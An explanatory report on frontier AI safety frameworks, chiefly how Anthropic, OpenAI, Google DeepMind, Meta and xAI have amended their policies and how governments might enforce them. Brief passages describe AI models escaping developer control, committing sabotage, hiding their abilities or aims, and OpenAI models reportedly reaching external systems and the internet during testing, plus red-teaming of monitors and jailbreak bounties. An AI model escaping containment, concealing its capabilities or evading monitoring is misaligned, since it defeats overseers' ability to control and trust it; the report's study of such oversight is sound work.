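# Enforcing AI Safety Frameworks: Government Enforcement Plans and Companies' Power to Amend Their Own Rules

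## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and what would it mean to enforce one?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains the most capable AI models sets out how it will test those models for catastrophic risks and reduce any it finds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

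Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, and they can rewrite them. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have created legal duties around them. This raises two pressing questions. Should a developer stay free to weaken its own framework? What must a law, or a proposal for one, specify before a government can hold a developer to its framework?

### Frontier models and catastrophic risks

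Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The definition includes models that have not been shown to be dangerous, which matters because many precautions only make sense before anyone knows.

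Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators. Legislators have mostly used a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25, which covers many more models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the Californian threshold and around fifteen more were between the two, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

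A company and a state prosecutor can also use "catastrophic risk" to mean quite different events. In California it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic uses the phrase more loosely, for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

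### One if-then commitment, step by step

Early frameworks were built on conditional promises. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company waits if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with the model-testing non-profit METR and later led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), explains the logic in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a good example to examine, although Anthropic has since replaced it.

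The "if" was a capability threshold. One such threshold, CBRN-3, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

A direct test of whether a model has crossed that line would involve giving novices a laboratory and seeing whether they release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers rely on substitutes. Karnofsky describes a range of these, from laboratory exercises with a less dangerous organism to written questions on biology and chemistry, which are inexpensive but prove much less. Under version 2.2, Anthropic started with a preliminary check. A model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model to receive one, or if six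 months of further improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. If staff could not show in the full assessment that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic would act as though it had.

The "then" was a pair of safeguards that Anthropic called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards. The company had to make the deployed model robust against persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Theft would undermine the first safeguard, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

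Under Karnofsky's model commitment, the developer neither deploys the model nor even stores it until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's commitment was less strict. If it could not implement the ASL-3 standards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. A stopgap might satisfy that commitment, and Anthropic would itself judge what was acceptable.

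The scheme did produce safeguards, with Anthropic activating the ASL-3 standards in May 2025. But the thresholds were less clear than the company had hoped. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

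### Where the frameworks came from, and who writes them

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within months with somewhat different frameworks. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in several risk categories and promised to deploy only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but at first reserved the right to choose the safeguards for each level case by case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment and allowed for later updates.

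Governments then asked for more safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced together. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised that, in the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK Government had added more signatories by February 2025.

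The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and the signatories kept the power to amend their own approaches, which "may evolve". They agreed to publish an update with their reasons when that happens. They also agreed that thresholds should reflect input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". Beyond that, each company decides what its framework contains. Anthropic has published more than most, but Williams and Freund observe that it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate.

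### Publishing a framework, following it, and having a good one

Requiring AI companies to "comply with safety frameworks" could mean imposing any of three duties: to publish a framework, to do what the published framework promises, or to have a framework good enough that following it would keep the risk low.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield publishes a framework with a single rule about biological weapons. Before each release, staff will test the model on 200 multiple-choice virology questions, and if it gets more than 90 percent right, they will install a filter that blocks any request naming one of 40 listed pathogens. The new model gets 94 percent, so Larkfield installs the filter, releases the model and reports all this publicly. Then a user misspells the name of a pathogen, the filter misses it, and the model explains how to grow the organism. An auditor who compared Larkfield's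 conduct with its framework would find no violation, because Larkfield did everything the framework required.

Real audits can have the same limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review but restricted it to procedural compliance. Their own study, for the non-profit SaferAI, comes closer to assessing adequacy. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that copied its peers' strongest practice on every criterion would score 51 percent. These scores are low, but they measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice.

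California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten listed topics, but the legislature set no level of risk that it has to achieve. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

A company can also weaken its duty to follow a framework by amending the framework. Suppose Larkfield has also promised to secure its weights against criminal hackers before it releases any model that scores above 95 percent. Its next model scores 97 percent, but the security work needs another four months. On Monday Larkfield changes "will secure" to "will work towards securing", and on Thursday it releases the model. The release would have broken the old framework but complies with the new one, even though the weights are as easy to steal as they were before the change. California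 would require a real company to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days if the change was material, but no official would have to approve it.

### The four steps of enforcement

Suppose instead that Larkfield released the model without making the edit. To enforce the framework, officials have to find out what happened, establish that it was a breach, decide on a response and impose it, and they can fail at any of these steps.

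Officials can learn from Larkfield's website what the company promised, but not how it guards its weights. Anderljung and colleagues list the usual remedies: powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits; a duty on companies to report serious accidents; and legal protection for whistleblowers.

To establish a breach, officials must then show that what the company did conflicts with a specific commitment in its framework. Larkfield made this easy by writing down a number, but actual developers seldom do so. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development, and describe tolerable risk in unmeasurable terms such as "acceptable". Even a clearly worded safeguard may depend on a threshold, and the company itself may be unable to tell whether its model has crossed it, as happened to Anthropic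 with biology. A regulator would have to argue the question with the people who built the model and ran the tests. This is one reason Anderljung and colleagues emphasize expert staff so strongly. They warn that regulators without such staff fall under the influence of the companies they oversee and enforce less.

Responses range from publicly naming the company to fining it or barring it from the market. The choice depends largely on the breach, since unprotected model weights need an urgent response and a late document does not. A fine alone would leave Larkfield's model on sale and its weights exposed, so officials may also need the power to order the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

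Imposing the response requires legal authority over the company, and often a court. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Under a licensing system, by contrast, the developer must show that it meets the standard before it may release the model, or even train it. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

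### Amendment, weakening and material modification

An amendment is any change a developer makes to its framework. A weakening is an amendment that lets the developer accept more risk, or do less to reduce it, than the previous version allowed. California law requires a company to publish and justify any "material modification" to its framework. The term roughly means a significant change, but the legislature did not define it.

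Whether a change to a framework is material is a separate question from whether it weakens the framework. A company that adds a new threshold with new safeguards has made a material change, but one that makes its framework stricter. Larkfield weakened its framework by altering a few words, and its lawyers might say that the edit was too small to be material.

Even a fair-minded reader can find it hard to tell whether some amendments weaken a framework. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and a company that drops a useless test has not obviously become less careful. Stelling and colleagues add that a developer might simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a log of changes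 and the reasons for them.

A developer can also accept more risk without amending its framework. Karnofsky suggested that early frameworks might contain an escape clause for use if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models. Williams and Freund recount that the second version of Anthropic's framework had such a clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. A rule about amendments would not apply to a company that invoked such a clause, because the framework's text would stay the same.

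## How has Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its RSP since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Most amendments changed a few passages, but two were much more substantial. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic made its testing rules more flexible. In version 3.0 (February 2026), it dropped its promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what its competitors did.

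### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer quoted this passage in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also set itself detailed rules for testing, including the share of computing power that testers had to use.

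In version 2.0, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but rewrote many of the detailed rules. It made smaller changes in March and May 2025. The table compares the main changes, using the changelog appended to the policy. A change counts as "looser" if it let Anthropic do less or accept more risk, and as "mixed" if it also required more of the company in another way.

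| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Reassess a model after three months of accumulated improvements | Reassess after six months | Looser |
| 2.0 | Strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability to replicate itself autonomously | Test further at that level, and prepare stronger safeguards faster | Looser |
| 2.0 | Run tests specified in advance | Make an affirmative case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Mixed |
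| 2.0 | Leave a safety margin for a sixfold scale-up | Give informal estimates of how further scaling will affect results | Looser |
| 2.0 | Protect ASL-2 models against "distillation", in which a rival trains a copy on a model's outputs | No such commitment | Looser |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI research ability | A threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Stricter |
| 2.0 | No Capability or Safeguard Reports | Both reports, with internal critique and input from outside experts | Stricter |
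| 2.1 | Define the next safety level before building models that reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | Looser |
| 2.1 | One general threshold for AI research ability | Two separate thresholds, with more detail on the safeguards for each | Clearer |
| 2.1 | No threshold for help to state weapons programmes | A threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Stricter |
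| 2.2 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Looser |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for most of the changes in version 2.0. It said the three-month interval had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

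Anthropic reported four lapses in its first year under the policy. Staff finished one round of tests three days late. They replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending it, although its ambiguous wording may have required an amendment. Some of their tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain they did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. For three of the four lapses, it also changed the policy's text, doubling the interval between rounds of tests, clarifying the ambiguous passage and replacing the margin with informal estimates.

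The 2025 changes attracted more attention. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold.

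Anthropic had disclosed the change, but not prominently. In its website note on version 2.1, the company announced the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but didn't mention the commitment this replaced. Readers had to open the policy's changelog or a marked-up copy to learn that Anthropic had dropped the old commitment.

The May 2025 amendment changed one footnote, on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the standard did not require protection against these insiders. The kind of biological catastrophe it had in mind would involve many people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a universal "jailbreak",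 a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

The amendment, which lowered the ASL-3 security requirement, took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the ASL-3 standards. The timing does not establish that the company would have failed the older requirement, and Anthropic did not mention the launch when it explained the change.

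### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised in its policy that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, except under the escape clause for a race with a less careful rival.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with two lists. The first covers the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do. The second gives recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. Both lists are organised around four capability thresholds.

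| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping better-resourced groups to develop novel weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
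| Sabotage by AI systems that have extensive access and that people rely on heavily | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, central logging, alignment tests and better attacks on its own safeguards | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the models' own goals |

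Anthropic expects to continuously meet its recommendations for the industry on known weapons and sabotage, though it does not guarantee this. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For these, it recommends security of roughly SL4, the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, while its own plan starts from ASL-3. At the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to stop malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Its own plan includes monitoring insiders, but the company does not promise that the monitoring will be sufficient.

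The policy still includes some promises to hold back models, in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

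News reports that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause were right about the unconditional commitment but omitted two conditional promises to delay. These promises apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by the fourth threshold, and they depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met. Neither promise applies when some competitors are careful and others are not.

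Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. RAND, for example, had described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

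Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also argued that a careful developer that paused alone might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics dispute whether these reasons justified the change.

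### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic replaced fixed requirements for future models with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says explicitly that they are not "hard commitments". Anthropic will grade its own progress publicly, and this publicity is supposed to create pressure to meet the goals. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

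Anthropic may change the goals in its Roadmap. It says in the policy that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it, but it names no one who must approve a change. Employees, the board and Anthropic's trustees receive the full Roadmap, and the public receives a redacted version.

Once Anthropic has completed or "meaningfully modified" a goal, it moves the old text to an archive. One entry in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* concerns attacks on the filters that block dangerous chemical and biological requests. In February 2026 the company aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal. Staff then built an automated attacker and compared it with bounties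 that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Anyone can check the dates and the original wording, but Anthropic measured its success with its own report, which compared its findings with those of the outsiders.

An earlier, simpler case involved one of the first goals, which was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. That was a sensible revision, though launching a project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce.

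Anthropic has also added goals. On 19 October it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Risk Reports and external review

Version 3.0 also committed Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must describe the threats it considered, its test results and its safeguards. It must estimate the remaining risk and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose if it considers a model significantly dangerous, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

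Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, has a chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It makes its case through eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how likely different kinds of misalignment are and whether safeguards would catch them. The chapter then lists limitations, including that the models may be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes.

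The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether development or deployment may go ahead. They need further approval only if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must then both agree.

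Anthropic has committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as robust as they are now. For the other safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can therefore relax some safeguards without amending the RSP, provided that it reports the change afterwards.

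Anthropic must commission a full review of a Risk Report by outside experts if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly unredacted copy. The company asks them to publish their assessment, including their view of the redactions, within 30 days of receiving the report. They can criticise Anthropic's decisions but cannot block them. When Anthropic introduced the system, none of its models required a review, although it was already running pilot reviews.

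In version 3.0, Anthropic loosened its commitments about what it would do before building or releasing a dangerous model, and tightened its commitments about what it would disclose.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. It reworded the threshold for automated research twice. This threshold matters more than the others because it determines which models count as highly capable. In February, the threshold was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either AI progress or researchers' productivity.

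Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) treats the threshold as crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On its website, Anthropic presented this definition as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

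In July, Anthropic made the second route to the threshold harder to meet. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it had seen before such help. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while growth in computing power slowed, leaving overall progress no faster than before, that could have crossed the threshold under the April version but not under the July one. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. The July wording states that aim more clearly, but it also loosens the policy, since any progress that passes the new test would have passed the old one.

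METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in early November, Anthropic warned in an amended securities filing that it might soon reach the threshold for accelerated progress. The warning concerned future models, as the company had not identified any current model as having crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Under the policy's new wording, a forecast can be enough, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling. But the duties to delay and to seek external review apply to a highly capable model, and it is unclear which model, if any, would qualify because of an expectation about later ones.

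In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Less severe damage now qualifies, but the model has to contribute more.

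Other revisions changed who sees and checks the Risk Reports. In April Anthropic made the policy stricter by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Previously the company only had to consult the Trust. In July Anthropic made the policy stricter again by requiring itself to disclose every redaction, but it also narrowed access to the complete reports. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to read them. Now at least 200 employees must receive the full text, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

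Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to include an unreleased model if, under any of the four thresholds, it posed significant risks beyond those of the public models. Under version 3.4, the risks must relate to misalignment or automated research, and must significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. An unreleased model whose only new danger concerned biological weapons would no longer have to be included. The most closely related changelog entries mention a refined approach to "off-cycle updates" and a new cut-off date for each report, but a reader could not infer this change from either.

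### Who can amend the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust therefore cannot veto an amendment, even one that would remove its existing veto over who reviews a Risk Report. It does have influence through the directors it elects. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a particularly broad role because the officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions about models under it.

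Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. It does not have to give advance notice, invite comments, get approval from anyone outside its own governance, or say whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser. The changelog lists eleven changes with explanations for version 2.0, but only two sentences and a link to the announcement for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller updates but lists none for version 3.0, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves.

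These rules cover only the voluntary policy, because Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic can also be stricter than its policy without amending it. Version 3.1 made this explicit by adding that the company might pause development even when none of the scenarios in the appendix applied. Anthropic went beyond the policy in November 2026, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

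These measures are not yet part of the RSP. UA.News reported that Anthropic is considering an amendment to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it formalizes them, Anthropic could shorten or abandon the waiting period without even the board vote required to amend the RSP.

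## Have other developers changed their frameworks, and do companies follow them?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their frameworks, loosening some rules and tightening others. It is harder to find out whether companies follow their rules, because most researchers who study the question score what companies publish, and few outsiders have seen internal evidence.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

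OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. Under the first version, it graded models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Under version 2, it tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also replaced the four grades with two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

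Some of these changes loosened the framework. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its ordinary rules for users and model behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to safety-test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its own list of changes. OpenAI tightened the framework in another respect by promising to report on its safeguards as well as its models' capabilities.

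The most disputed passage in OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

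Suppose a rival releases a model that will explain to anyone how to grow a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI has a model with the same ability and a filter that blocks most such requests, but not reliably enough to meet its own framework. Under the clause, OpenAI could release the model anyway, arguing that people who want the information can already get it from the rival. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but it gets weaker if several developers rely on it, because each then only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful one. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the clause's conditions.

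OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious without amending anything. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and that it would set up an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, according to the text of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. Anyone tracking changes to OpenAI's rules now has to follow both documents.

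OpenAI began preparing a larger rewrite of its framework after an accident. On 18 August 2026 it disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company tightened its controls on network access and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. If its models were reaching the Critical threshold, the pause was consistent with version 2 of the framework, which calls for safeguards during development at that level.

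OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. It described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

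These rules are stricter than those of 2025 for models that are still inside the company, the kind involved in both of OpenAI's recent failures. They are also OpenAI's own description of its controls, though an outsider could check the 35-second limit by timing it. Outsiders have tested one related system, OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned AI agents. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking it and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

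### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, mostly by adding rules. In February it recommended a level of security for each of its critical capability levels and described how it would deal with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could be used to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

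In its February revision, however, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's framework already had its escape clause for a race with a less careful rival, and OpenAI added a similar one in April. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had included their competitors' conduct in their frameworks as a possible reason to do less.

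That February, Google also abandoned a 2018 promise that was not part of its framework. After employees protested against a military contract, the company had said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford writes that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it removed the commitment. He allows that the change may have been merited, but objects that a company can withdraw from such a promise at any time, for any reason, with few immediate consequences.

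Meta published its first framework around the same time, shortly before the Paris AI summit. It said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and would not release a model that posed a high risk. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's model may no longer meet that test, so Meta's obligations can shrink without any change to the text.

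xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when the deadline passed in May. The final version appeared in August, with unusually precise limits. For example, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. An outsider could easily establish a breach of that rule, but a model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would pass.

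### What the scores measure

In 2025, academic researchers scored sixteen companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities. The researchers turned these into a detailed rubric and gave credit for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed.

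The sixteen companies scored 52 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent. They scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

That last figure is alarming, but the eleven companies may still have protected their weights, because the scores measure only what companies published about their security. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing, and one that described mediocre security in detail could score well. Some reticence is sensible, because a full account of a company's defences would help attackers. But the scores do show that the public had no way of knowing whether most of these companies had kept their promise.

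In an assessment for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve frameworks a median score of 18 percent. They compared the companies' promises with good practice in risk management, whereas the White House study compared the companies' disclosed conduct with their promises. A company that promised little and kept its word could therefore do well in the White House study and badly in SaferAI's.

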